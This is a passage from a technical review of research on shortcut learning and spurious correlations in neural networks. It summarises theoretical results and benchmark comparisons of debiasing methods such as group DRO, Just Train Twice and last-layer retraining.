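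Like Murali and colleagues' prediction depth, this measures each feature before the features compete. Marty and colleagues then trained new networks on the full task with different amounts of data. To see which feature each network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and measured how much accuracy fell.

The networks switched at about the predicted sizes. In the contest between colour and digit, they relied on colour when data were scarce and on the digit later. In the contest between digit and watermark, reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate sizes, then declined as the networks learned the watermarks. When Marty and colleagues varied how predictive or complex the features were, predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 and lay close to the line where the two are equal. Making colour less predictive brought forward the switch to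 the digit. Making the digit less predictive brought forward the switch away from it, and larger banks of watermarks delayed that switch. (A figure caption in the paper has larger banks bringing the switch forward, which contradicts both the text and the formula.)

The theory was less accurate about how networks switch. It predicts that the learner switches from one feature to another at a single point, but the networks switched gradually and used both for a while. Marty and colleagues attribute this to their choice of candidate rules, no two of which share a feature. In natural data, where many features each predict a little, the best compressor might mix several of them at every dataset size, and there might be no clear window.

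The test is also small. The digits are real, but the colours, watermarks and label errors are artificial, and the network was fully connected, with two hidden layers. Larger tests would take a lot of compute because each estimate of a feature's complexity requires training many networks from scratch. The method also requires the designer to know every relevant feature in advance and be able to isolate it, and designers usually lack this knowledge and ability. Ordinary validation data would not reveal the upper limit. In the watermark contest, learning the unreliable rule raises the best possible accuracy on images from the same two sources from 85% to 100%, so a designer who checked only accuracy on those images would see an improvement.

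Other results suggest that networks do not always behave like ideal compressors. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem describes a network that stays with a shortcut despite having enough data to learn the better feature on its own. Shah and colleagues' networks ignored perfectly predictive features in favour of one limited to 95% accuracy. An ideal compressor compares finished rules, but gradient descent has to reach the better rule from wherever it starts, and a shortcut learned earlier can slow it down. The crossing point can therefore be read as the amount of data that makes the intended rule worth learning, though a network with that much data may still not learn it.

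### When the shortcut fits perfectly

If the shortcut fits every training example as well as the intended rule does, the denominator is zero and there is no crossing point. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case. The task is to recognise strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. The training set contains every string of up to four digits, and only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a rule that lists those two strings classifies the whole set correctly. That rule may also be shorter than one that compares the two counts, but it wrongly rejects 000111. Repeating the training strings would not help, because both rules already classify them all correctly.

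Yang and colleagues study the same problem in language models that write out their intermediate steps. An ordinary model reads everything written so far, including text irrelevant to the current step. It may learn to copy a number from that text that happens to equal the answer in the training examples. A *recursive* model solves each subproblem in a separate context and passes back only the answer, so it never reads the irrelevant text. Yang and colleagues prove that if the shortest rule using the irrelevant text is shorter than any rule that ignores it, a learner that picks the shorter rule will get some subproblem from its training data wrong when that subproblem appears alone.

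They trained both kinds of model, with the same transformer design, to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 10. With enough data, both became almost perfect on new expressions like those in training. They then tested the models on expressions whose working was longer than any in training. At 1.5 to 2 times the training limit, the ordinary model was 14.2% accurate and the recursive one 99.6%. At more than five times the limit, the scores were 9.7% and 76.4%. Transformers can fail on longer working for reasons other than shortcuts, so this comparison alone does not show that the ordinary model had been copying.

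The recursive model still has the same bias toward short rules. It avoids the shortcut because the designer removed the shortcut from its input, which requires knowing in advance which parts of the input the answer should not depend on.

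## When the shortcut predicts better than the intended feature

More data favour the intended rule only if it fits the training labels better than the shortcut does. If the shortcut fits better and is also simpler, it has the shorter description length at every dataset size. If it fits better but is more complex, it overtakes the intended rule once there are enough examples, as the source-reading rule does. This happens with fewer examples if a method weakens the preference for simple rules.

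In the noisy version of the cows and camels example, the background matches 95% of the recorded labels and the shape matches 90%. A larger network does not change these percentages, so the background still fits the labels better.

### An exact switching point

In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Li (2026) works out when training switches to the shortcut in a very small model. The intended feature Z, the shortcut S and the label Y each take the value −1 or +1. A feature with correlation c matches the label with probability (1 + c)/2. The intended feature has correlation γ everywhere, while the shortcut's correlation averages ρ_train over the training sources and equals ρ_test at test time.

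The classifier predicts the sign of w_Z Z + w_S S. Training minimises the logistic loss plus a ridge penalty on the squared weights. When the two features have equal magnitude and both weights are positive, the classifier's prediction has the same sign as the feature with the larger weight.

If the intended feature is perfect (γ = 1), training still gives a positively correlated shortcut some weight, but always less than it gives the intended feature. The classifier then makes no errors even where the shortcut reverses, although its margins shrink there. If the intended feature is noisy, the classifier switches to the shortcut when

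ρ_train > γ

The proof swaps the two weights. The loss at (w_Z, w_S) exceeds the loss at (w_S, w_Z) by ½(ρ_train − γ)(w_Z − w_S), and the ridge penalty is the same at both points. So whenever ρ_train exceeds γ, a solution that gives the intended feature more weight than the shortcut is worse than the same solution with the weights swapped.

Whether the switch does harm depends on the test data. The classifier's error rate now exceeds that of the intended rule by

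(γ − ρ_test) / 2

This is positive only if ρ_test is below γ, and the classifier does worse than guessing only if ρ_test is below zero. In the noisy cows and camels example, γ is 0.8 and ρ_train is 0.9, so the classifier learns to use the background. As in the earlier table, the formula then gives a loss of 40 points at the zoo, where ρ_test is 0, and a gain of five points where the background stays reliable.

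Li ran simulations with γ = 0.55 and ρ_train = 0.80, so the intended feature matched the training labels 77.5% of the time and the shortcut matched them 90% of the time. Li then tested the same trained classifiers on two test sets. A classifier that follows the shortcut is wrong 65% of the time when ρ_test = −0.30 and 15% of the time when ρ_test = 0.70. The intended rule is wrong 22.5% of the time on both. As the formulas predict, the trained classifiers failed on the first test set and beat the intended rule on the second.

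More data make the learner more likely to choose the shortcut. If it chooses between the two single-feature rules by counting errors on n examples, the probability that it chooses the shortcut is at least 1 − exp(−n(ρ_train − γ)²/8). With these settings, this lower bound is 79% for 200 examples and 99% for 600.

Both features have the same form and scale, so ease of learning does not affect the result. The model therefore shows that predictive power alone can produce reliance on a shortcut. It does not predict where a real network would switch between features, because Hermann and colleagues found that scale also matters.

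### Random errors in the labels

Li's noise affects only the intended feature, whereas random errors in the recorded labels weaken both features and lead to a different result. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) study a linear classifier with more weights than training examples. The intended feature separates the true labels perfectly, but a fraction η of the recorded labels is flipped at random. The classifier can use irrelevant inputs to memorise the examples that its main feature gets wrong.

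Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights. Let a be the share of aligned examples before the labels flip, n the number of examples and C the average cost of memorising one. Write w_c for the weights that a classifier relying on the intended feature puts on that feature, and w_s for the corresponding weights of a classifier relying on the shortcut. Qiao and Low prove that, with high probability, the shortcut solution is the smaller one if

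‖w_c‖² − ‖w_s‖² ≥ n(1 − a)(1 − 2η)C

The left side is the extra weight that the intended feature needs, assumed to be non-negative. The right side, n(1 − a)(1 − 2η), is the number of additional examples that a classifier using the shortcut has to memorise. For 1,000 images, of which 95% are aligned, this is 50 without label errors, 40 when 10% of labels are wrong and 25 when 25% are wrong. Label noise therefore reduces the penalty for using the shortcut. More data increases it again, because the intended feature is still the better predictor.

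The kind of labelling error matters as well as the amount. If annotators press the wrong key at random, the object's shape still predicts the labels better than the background does, though by a smaller margin, and more data helps the model learn to use shape. If annotators guess from the scenery, the background can become the better predictor, and more data then makes the model more likely to rely on it.

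Qiao and Low also tested methods that use several training environments, including invariant risk minimisation and V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between environments. Both discourage memorisation because their penalties can reverse the gradient on an example once the model becomes too confident about it. On the two-class Colored MNIST, both lost much less accuracy than ordinary training as label noise increased.

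That advantage mostly disappeared on photographs. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after 10% of the training labels were flipped. In the first two columns, each group was its own environment, and ordinary training also weighted the environments equally. In the last two columns, there were two environments with slightly different mixes of groups.

| Method | Waterbirds, groups known | CelebA, groups known | Waterbirds, two environments | CelebA, two environments |
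|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.7% → 61.4% | 88.1% → 63.1% | 81.5% → 64.6% | 71.7% → 65.4% |
| Group DRO | 84.9% → 61.9% | 87.6% → 63.0% | 82.6% → 65.6% | 71.9% → 61.7% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 87.0% → 58.8% | 88.0% → 59.3% | 78.5% → 63.3% | 75.4% → 62.4% |
| V-REx | 87.4% → 59.2% | 89.3% → 60.2% | 78.3% → 66.6% | 73.9% → 69.9% |

No method was consistently best. Qiao and Low suggest that pretrained networks need little further training and so memorise less. They also suspect that the shortcut in CelebA, gender, may be harder to learn than the intended feature, hair colour. The shortcut's strength differed by less than two points between the two environments, compared with ten in Colored MNIST, so the invariance methods had little variation to use.

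### A shortcut with information of its own

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* examines a case where the shortcut provides information in training that the intended features lack. The task is to predict how often one optimisation algorithm beats another on a given mathematical function. The inputs are 59 measurements of the function's values at 500 sample points. Both algorithms in the main experiment use only the order of the values, so stretching the values without changing their order does not change the outcome, but it does change 23 of the 59 measurements.

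The study scores predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. A model trained on all 59 measurements scored 0.85 on the original test functions and 0.23 on stretched ones. A model restricted to the 36 measurements that stretching doesn't affect scored 0.45 on both. The other 23 evidently helped in training, but relying on them made predictions on the stretched functions worse than leaving them out.

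Doubling the training set with new, unstretched functions did not fix this, and R² on stretched functions stayed at 0.27 or below. Using measurements computed from ranks instead of values gave an R² of 0.66 on both test sets. But when a model received both kinds of measurement, its R² on stretched functions was again at most 0.25.

Two remedies worked, but both lowered R² on the original functions. Using ranks alone lowered it by 0.19. Adding stretched copies of the training functions, with the algorithms rerun on each, raised the combined model's R² on stretched functions to 0.69.

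For algorithms that search using the values themselves, the same measurements contain legitimate information. Stretching changed those algorithms' results, and using ranks did not protect against the stretching. The researchers could identify the shortcut only because they knew how each algorithm worked. The evidence is also narrow because the test functions were new variants of the same 24 types used in training. The comparison between 0.23 and 0.45 is inconclusive once the uncertainty accounts for the choice of function types.

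### The same data with the roles exchanged

Chen and colleagues' graphs showed that, without such outside knowledge, pooled data may not be enough to identify which feature is the shortcut. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove that this remains true when one feature predicts better. Their proof uses two ways of generating the same dataset, each of which mixes two environments in equal parts without recording which environment each example came from.

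| | First process | Second process |
|---|---|---|
| Intended feature | Shape: the label follows it 75% of the time | Colour: the label follows it 85% of the time |
| Shortcut | Colour: matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other | Shape: matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other |

In the pooled data from either process, shape and colour both match the label in 63.75% of examples, only shape matches in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. Because the two datasets are statistically identical, no learner can tell them apart. A learner that assumes the intended feature predicts better will choose colour. That choice is correct in the second process, but in the first it will fail badly if the colours later reverse.

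The example illustrates a general result. Lin and colleagues prove that, for any pooled distribution of this kind, another process can produce the same distribution with one of the original shortcuts as an intended feature.

They then built both versions from handwritten digits. The first is two-class Colored MNIST. In the second, colour determines the label and shape is the shortcut. In both test sets, the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. The EIIL method infers the environments from an ordinary model's errors, then searches for features that are stable across them.

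| Method | Test accuracy, shape intended | Test accuracy, colour intended |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the intended feature only | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, given the environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL scored 53 points higher than ordinary training on the first version and 62 points lower on the second. In effect, it avoided colour both times. Only the method that was given the environments did well on both.

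### What can break the tie

A designer can escape the impossibility result by adding information or an assumption. Each kind has its own requirements.

| Addition | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Environments | The intended feature's link to the label is the same in all of them, and the link of every shortcut changes enough to detect |
| Group labels | They record the attribute that really is the shortcut, and the data contain conflicting examples |
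| Auxiliary variables, such as time or place | They add nothing about the label once the intended feature is known, and some way of dividing the data by them exposes each shortcut |
| An assumption about simplicity | The shortcut is reliably easier, or reliably harder, for the network in question, and the designer knows which |

Group labels are the most direct way to identify the shortcut, because a person has already decided what it is. Assuming that the shortcut is the simpler feature requires no extra data, but this assumption is the hardest to check. Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice and EIIL all depend on a version of it.

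Lin and colleagues state the requirements for auxiliary variables precisely. Let A be the auxiliary variables, g any function that divides the examples into environments according to A, and H the remaining uncertainty about the label. The first condition is that no division makes the intended feature look unstable:

H(Y | Z_c, g(A)) = H(Y | Z_c) for every g

The second is that, for each shortcut, some division does reveal a change:

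H(Y | Z_s) − H(Y | Z_s, g(A)) > 0 for some g

Their method trains the dividing function to reveal as much instability as possible and the main model to minimise it. They prove that, under some further assumptions, both conditions are necessary and, with a suitable penalty, sufficient for the method to select exactly the intended features.

The first condition rules out dividing the data by label or giving every example its own freely chosen weight. Either method could separate the examples that the intended feature gets right from those it gets wrong, which would make even a stable feature look unstable.

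In one simulation, the intended feature matched the label 80% of the time. The shortcut matched it 99.9% of the time in the first half of the data and 90% in the second, so the shortcut was the better predictor. Ordinary training's lowest accuracy across four test sets was 7.6%. Using time as the auxiliary variable raised this to 64.7%, close to the 65.3% that invariant risk minimisation reached with the true environments.

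On real data, accuracy depended on the choice of auxiliary variables. Lin and colleagues trained a model to detect smiles in CelebA, with gender as the shortcut. The worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one auxiliary attribute, the same as with ordinary training, and 67.3% with seven. In a task that classified land cover from satellite data, accuracy on a new continent was 58.3% with ordinary training, 62.5% with climate as the auxiliary variable, and 66.1% with location. Climate directly helps predict land cover, so it violates the first condition.

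### When using every feature works better

Using only stable features may make predictions worse, even when the designer knows which features are stable. Many methods for finding stable features assume that the causes of an outcome keep the same relationship to it while other correlations change. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data about health, employment, education, benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models on some natural domains, such as particular groups of people, and tested them on others.

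They sorted each task's features using published research and expert advice. In the diabetes task, for example, education and former smoking counted as causes, and high blood pressure as an effect. Obesity counted only as an arguable cause, because diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain. They then trained many kinds of model on each set of features.

Models with all the features had the best accuracy in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, on both the training domains and new ones. Models using the wider set of arguable causes also did better than those using the strict set. The causal models did not lose less accuracy when the domain changed, and in seven tasks they lost significantly more than the models with all the features.

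The most surprising result is that adding effects of the outcome to its causes as training features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had such effects. Models trained on the effects alone did no better in the training domains than always giving the same answer, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in new domains.

One task, predicting whether students would answer a question correctly, was an exception to the general pattern. Dropping the feature for the skill being tested improved accuracy in new domains. But that feature is almost certainly a cause of whether students answer correctly, so the exception does not support the case for causal features.

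These results do not refute the theory that using the full set of causes gives the best worst-case accuracy when the other features can change by any amount. Real datasets rarely record every cause, and the changes between these domains may have been mild. The strict causal sets were also sometimes tiny, with five features out of 7,491 in two hospital tasks, and in seven tasks the causal models usually predicted the most common answer. The comparison therefore partly reflects how much information each model had. In terms of Li's model, though, the results illustrate that a correlation can weaken and still be worth using, provided that it stays stronger than the alternative.

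### Why fitting the training distribution rewards the shortcut

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, show that the model with the best score on familiar data can rely partly on a shortcut even when the label depends only on the intended feature. They study linear regression with a ridge penalty of strength λ. To measure reliance on the shortcut, they replace an example's intended feature with an unrelated one and calculate the covariance C between the model's output and the original label. Any positive covariance must come from the shortcut.

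With no penalty and more examples than input dimensions, C is zero on average. With a penalty, it becomes positive. Given enough data and a suitably standardised intended feature, the penalty that minimises test loss on familiar data provably lies in a range where C is positive and still rising as the penalty grows. A designer who tunes the penalty λ on ordinary validation data will therefore get a model that relies partly on the shortcut.

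Suppose the intended feature and the shortcut are each a single number with variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the label equals the intended feature. An effective penalty of 0.1 shrinks the weight on the intended feature from 1 to about 0.81 and gives the shortcut a weight of about 0.14. The shortcut makes up for part of the lost signal, and the mean squared error is 0.014. Setting the shortcut's weight to zero afterwards would raise the error to 0.037.

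Retraining on the intended feature alone with the same effective penalty gives an error of 0.008 in this example, so the shortcut is not necessary for low error. The theorem compares different penalties on a model that has both features, so it does not show that removing a shortcut raises the loss.

The cost appears when the two features become independent. If the predictions and the target both have mean 0 and variance 1, the squared error is then at least

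2 − 2√(1 − C²)

which is about 0.09 for C = 0.3 and 0.40 for C = 0.6.

Bombari and Mondelli also prove that a very wide network with a random, fixed first layer behaves like linear regression with a positive penalty, even if the designer sets none. Such a network can therefore keep relying on the shortcut where linear regression without a penalty would not. The size of the penalty depends on the activation function, and it was close to zero for one nearly linear function.

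### Which examples lose when a shortcut goes

Removing a shortcut can lower accuracy on some images and raise it on others, and average accuracy shows only the net change. In the noisy cows and camels example, with independent errors, the background matches the label and the shape does not in 9.5% of images, while the reverse is true in 4.5%. Removing the background makes the model wrong on the first group and right on the second, so overall accuracy falls by five percentage points.

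When there is more than one shortcut, removing one can also hurt examples whose intended feature is perfectly clear. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives an exact condition for a linear model whose features are independent given the label. Each feature that matches the label with probability p has a strength

s = ln( p / (1 − p) )

For a group of examples whose intended feature is right, the margin M is the strength of the intended feature, plus the strengths of the shortcuts that point the right way, minus the strengths of those that point the wrong way. The model classifies the group correctly if M is positive. Now suppose training on edited examples makes the model ignore shortcut j, which was pointing the right way. The group goes from right to wrong exactly when

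0 < M ≤ s_j

In a variation of the cow and camel example, the photographs also have a watermark that matches the label 90% of the time. Shape and watermark each have a strength of 2.20, and the background has a strength of 2.94. For a clear photograph with the wrong background and the right watermark, M is 2.20 + 2.20 − 2.94 = 1.46, so the model gets it right. Without the watermark, M is −0.74 and the model gets it wrong. For photographs with both shortcuts wrong, M rises from −2.94 to −0.74 without the watermark, but the model still gets them wrong.

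Alavi proves that accuracy on the worst group never falls as training removes more shortcuts, although accuracy on other groups can fall. Every group is classified correctly once the log-odds of the intended feature exceed the combined log-odds of the remaining shortcuts. The same rule holds for max-margin classifiers on noiseless data, with each feature's squared scale replacing its log-odds, so the loss of accuracy in that case depends on the features' availability rather than their predictive power.

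In a test with pictures of cats and dogs, each of four added marks matched the label 95% of the time, while the animals alone allowed about 73% accuracy. An ordinary network scored 99.2% on familiar data and 0% on the worst group. Removing all four marks raised accuracy on the worst group to 70.9%. It also lowered accuracy by an average of 8.5 points in groups that the theory predicted would be unaffected, because the network had been relying on the marks to classify animals it could not recognise.

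In a version of Waterbirds with misleading watermarks as well as backgrounds, the losses were small. Removing only the background lowered accuracy on birds with the wrong watermark from 97.3% to 93.5% and raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Alavi discloses that AI tools drafted the proofs and helped design the experiments. The theorems were checked through a separate model-based review and numerical simulations, and 98.4% of the predicted losses occurred in the simulations.

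### Re-fitting the shortcut in the new setting

These losses arise when a model either uses a shortcut unchanged or discards it. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) instead proposes keeping the shortcut and relearning how it relates to the label after the data change. Its method, Stable Feature Boosting, does this with unlabelled examples from the new setting.

One method first learns a predictor that uses only stable features, for instance with invariant risk minimisation. In the new setting, this predictor's predictions serve as provisional labels, and a second predictor is trained to predict them from the unstable features alone. The method then corrects for the known error rate of the provisional labels and combines the two predictors.

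The two-class Colored MNIST shows why this can work. A model that avoids colour can be at most 75% accurate there, while the reversed colour rule would be 90% accurate on the test set. The digits supply provisional labels that are 75% correct. Among test images of one colour, 90% have the opposite label from the one that colour predicted in training, and the provisional labels agree with that opposite label in 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of cases. Correcting for the errors in the provisional labels recovers the true figure, (0.70 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.90. The second predictor therefore learns a rule that is 90% accurate from labels that are only 75% correct.

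The theory rests on three assumptions. The stable feature must have the same relationship to the label in every setting, it must be informative about the label in the new setting, and the two features must be independent given the label and the setting. The third assumption fails if, for example, camels are harder to make out against sand. Errors in the provisional labels would then depend on the background, and the second predictor would learn those errors as if they were correct labels.

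Some labels also depend on a combination of features, as in the XOR task, where one feature alone predicts nothing. A second predictor trained separately would miss this. The method also still starts from a stable predictor, so the designer needs environments or other extra information to know which feature is stable.

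## Measured gains on benchmarks and what explains them

Most of the gains described so far come from the papers that introduced the methods, and each paper chose its own network, baseline and tuning. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy these papers report for ordinary training ranges from 40% to 73%, a spread as large as many of the gains. Comparisons that train several methods under the same rules report less favorable results.

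### Eight methods under one set of rules

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, compared ordinary training with seven other methods on three datasets. For each dataset, they used the same network and the same search over learning rates and weight decay for every method. They chose the settings by validation accuracy with all groups weighted equally, so even the methods that train without group labels benefited from those labels.

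CelebA has one known shortcut, while *Biased MNIST*, built for the study, has seven. Each Biased MNIST image is a grid of nine cells with the target digit in one of them. The digit's colour, its position, the background colour, the distracting shapes in the other cells and three other properties each match the digit in 70% of training images but are unrelated to it in the test images. GQA-OOD asks questions about photographs and averages accuracy on common and rare answers.

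Five of the methods, including RUBi and Learning Not to Learn, need labels for the shortcut. RUBi trains a branch to answer from the shortcut alone and gives less weight to examples that this branch gets right. Learning Not to Learn penalises features from which a classifier can predict the shortcut. When there were several possible shortcuts to label, Shrestha and colleagues labelled one at a time and averaged the results.

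| Method | Shortcut labels in training | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 80.3% | 42.0% | 44.8% |
| Upweighting rare groups | Yes | 87.4% | 30.1% | 30.0% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.5% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| RUBi | Yes | 87.2% | 38.9% | 24.1% |
| Learning Not to Learn | Yes | 79.2% | 40.6% | 28.6% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 79.8% | 38.7% | 39.3% |
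| Learning from Failure | No | 77.8% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 88.6% | 41.3% | 46.9% |

No method was best on all three datasets. Three of the methods with shortcut labels gained seven or eight points on CelebA, but all five of these methods did worse than ordinary training on Biased MNIST and GQA-OOD. Learning from Failure gained a lot on Biased MNIST but lost a little on CelebA. Small differences on CelebA and GQA-OOD mean little, because each model ran only once.

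Labelling more of the shortcuts did not help. On Biased MNIST, the five methods still scored below ordinary training when all seven shortcuts were labelled. Seven properties with ten values each give ten million groups, so most groups contain no training images. On GQA-OOD, group DRO scored 46.9% with two groups and 10.8% with 115.

Shrestha and colleagues also tested how much each method depends on knowing the test distribution. If p_g is group g's share of the data and Acc_g its accuracy, they select models by

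Acc(α) = Σ p_g^α Acc_g / Σ p_g^α

Nine versions of each method were trained, and one was picked for each of seven values of α between −1 and 2, where α sets how much each group counts in the choice. Setting α = 1 weights groups as in training, α = 0 weights them equally, and a negative α favours rare groups. On CelebA, accuracy on blond men varied most with α for upweighting, group DRO and RUBi. It varied least for Learning Not to Learn and invariant risk minimisation, which had not improved on ordinary training.

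One attempt to reproduce the published results of Learning from Failure on CelebA was unsuccessful. With the usual setting, q = 0.7, the method scored 86% on blond men but did badly on the other groups, and q = 0.1 worked best. More generally, methods that became more accurate on people with blond hair became less accurate on people with other hair colours. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from predicting "blond" more often rather than recognising hair colour better.

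### When another shortcut takes over

A network that stops using one shortcut may switch to another. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) tested this on six artificial language datasets. Three contain questions about pairs of number sequences, such as whether the first number of one is larger than the first number of the other. The other three contain questions about pairs of sentences, which require recognising synonyms, applying "and" and "or", or working out what a pronoun refers to.

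Every dataset contains two shortcuts. The known one is a particular word or number that accompanies one of the two answers, and the hidden one is a match between parts of the two sequences. The researchers trained BERT with three methods that target only the known shortcut. Reweighting multiplies an example's loss by 1 − p, where p is the probability that a shortcut-only model gives the right answer. Product of experts combines the shortcut-only model's predictions with BERT's, much as residual fitting does. Confidence regularisation trains BERT to be less certain where the known shortcut predicts well.

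The middle columns of the table give the reliance on the hidden shortcut, where 0.5 means none and 1 means the answers always follow it. The last column gives the accuracy of ordinary training on examples with neither shortcut.

| Task | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation | Accuracy without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare first numbers | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.603 | 0.587 | 94.5% |
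| Compare sums | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.563 | 83.0% |
| Test divisibility of sums | 0.687 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.760 | 49.9% |
| Recognise synonyms | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 | 67.6% |
| Apply "and" and "or" | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 | 100.0% |
| Resolve pronouns | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 | 50.2% |

Reweighting and product of experts almost eliminated reliance on the known shortcut but raised reliance on the hidden one in all six tasks. Confidence regularisation raised reliance on the hidden shortcut in three tasks and lowered it in the other three, although the paper describes the increase as consistent.

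After reweighting or product of experts, BERT followed the hidden shortcut almost completely on synonyms, divisibility and pronouns. When Ravichander and colleagues removed the hidden shortcut from the data as well, accuracy on divisibility and pronouns stayed between 49.9% and 52.8% with every method, because BERT could not learn those two tasks. On comparing first numbers, which it could learn, reweighting raised accuracy from 86.7% to 95.5%.

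In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found similar shifts in images. Models trained on their dataset, UrbanCars, classify cars as urban types, such as sedans, or country types, such as trucks. The background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the car's type in 95% of training images, independently of one another, so both fail to match in only 0.25%.

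The table shows how far accuracy falls, in percentage points, from its average on data like the training set.

| Method | Average accuracy | Only background wrong | Only object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
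| Just Train Twice, first model trained for one pass | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, first model trained for two passes | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | 97.3% | −15.0 | −3.6 | −36.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

When group DRO is given only background labels, it does not discourage a network from relying on the object. The object matches the car label 95% of the time in every group defined by car and background, so a network that relies on it does equally well on all of them.

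Just Train Twice has a different problem because the network learns the two shortcuts, background and object, at different times. After one pass through the data, its predictions on balanced images agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The errors from the first pass therefore tend to be images with misleading backgrounds, and giving them more weight pushes the network towards relying on the object. Giving more weight to errors from the second pass pushed it towards the background instead.

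Even so, every method in the table did better than ordinary training when both shortcuts were wrong, and spectral decoupling did not increase reliance on either shortcut. Li and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on validation images to decide when to stop training, so all of these results depend on group labels.

Last Layer Ensemble trains several final layers on top of one shared network, using images edited to disrupt a different shortcut for each layer. Another classifier sets the weight each layer gets on a new image. The method needs no shortcut labels, but the designer has to know which shortcuts exist and how to edit images to disrupt them.

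In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, many training images of cartons carry a watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image cut a ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. When only the last layer was retrained, the rise was 30 points with ordinary training and 36 with training on images with altered textures. However, the validation set has only 50 images per class, so the extra six points amount to three images. UrbanCars provides much stronger evidence that reducing one shortcut can increase reliance on another.

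### Learned, but given too little weight

A network that follows a shortcut may still have learned the intended feature. In Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds scored 73.8% on the worst group. The same network scored 93.7% when the backgrounds in the test images were replaced with plain grey. A network trained without any images of birds on mismatched backgrounds scored 38.4% with the original backgrounds and 94% with grey ones, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey.

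These networks could evidently recognise the birds, but their last layer gave too much weight to the background. The last layer takes the list of features computed by the rest of the network and combines them into a score for each class. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore replace only that layer:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze everything below it.
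3. Take held-out examples with group labels. Keep all of those in the smallest group and an equal number, chosen at random, from each of the others.
4. Run these examples through the frozen network and train a logistic regression on the resulting features, with a penalty that drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat the last two steps ten times with different random subsets, average the weights, and use the result as the new last layer.

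The only setting to tune is the strength of the penalty, which is chosen using half of the held-out data before retraining on all of it.

Suppose a network that distinguishes cows from camels has one feature for shape and one for background. Each is +1 when it suggests a cow and −1 when it suggests a camel, and the last layer gives them weights of 1 and 2. A camel on grass then scores −1 + 2 = 1 and is misclassified as a cow. In a balanced set, the background matches the label only half the time, so a regression that refits the last layer on that set gives the background a weight near zero. The camel's score becomes negative, although the network's features have not changed.

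Retraining on held-out data worked better than retraining on examples the network had already seen, presumably because the network had memorised the conflicting ones and their features no longer revealed any mistake.

Last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. This is about as good as group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set. The comparison with Just Train Twice is less even because that method uses the validation labels only for tuning, while last-layer retraining also trains on them.

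Retraining only the last layer can't recover features the network didn't extract. On images where shape and texture conflict, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining only its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on the altered images raised it to 81.4%. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) also reports that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. Retraining a classifier on features selected from all layers improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

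### How much of the gain comes from the last layer

If robust training methods work by teaching a network better features, they should keep their advantage after every network's last layer is retrained. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this on six datasets in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They trained some networks in the ordinary way, some with classes or groups reweighted, and some with group DRO, then retrained each network's last layer on group-balanced data.

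On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 68.8% on the worst group and group DRO scored 90.6%. After the last layer was retrained, the scores were 91.1% and 90%. No robust method ended up more than one or two points ahead of ordinary training on any dataset. Retraining also did not improve the best group DRO runs, whose last layers were apparently already close to optimal.

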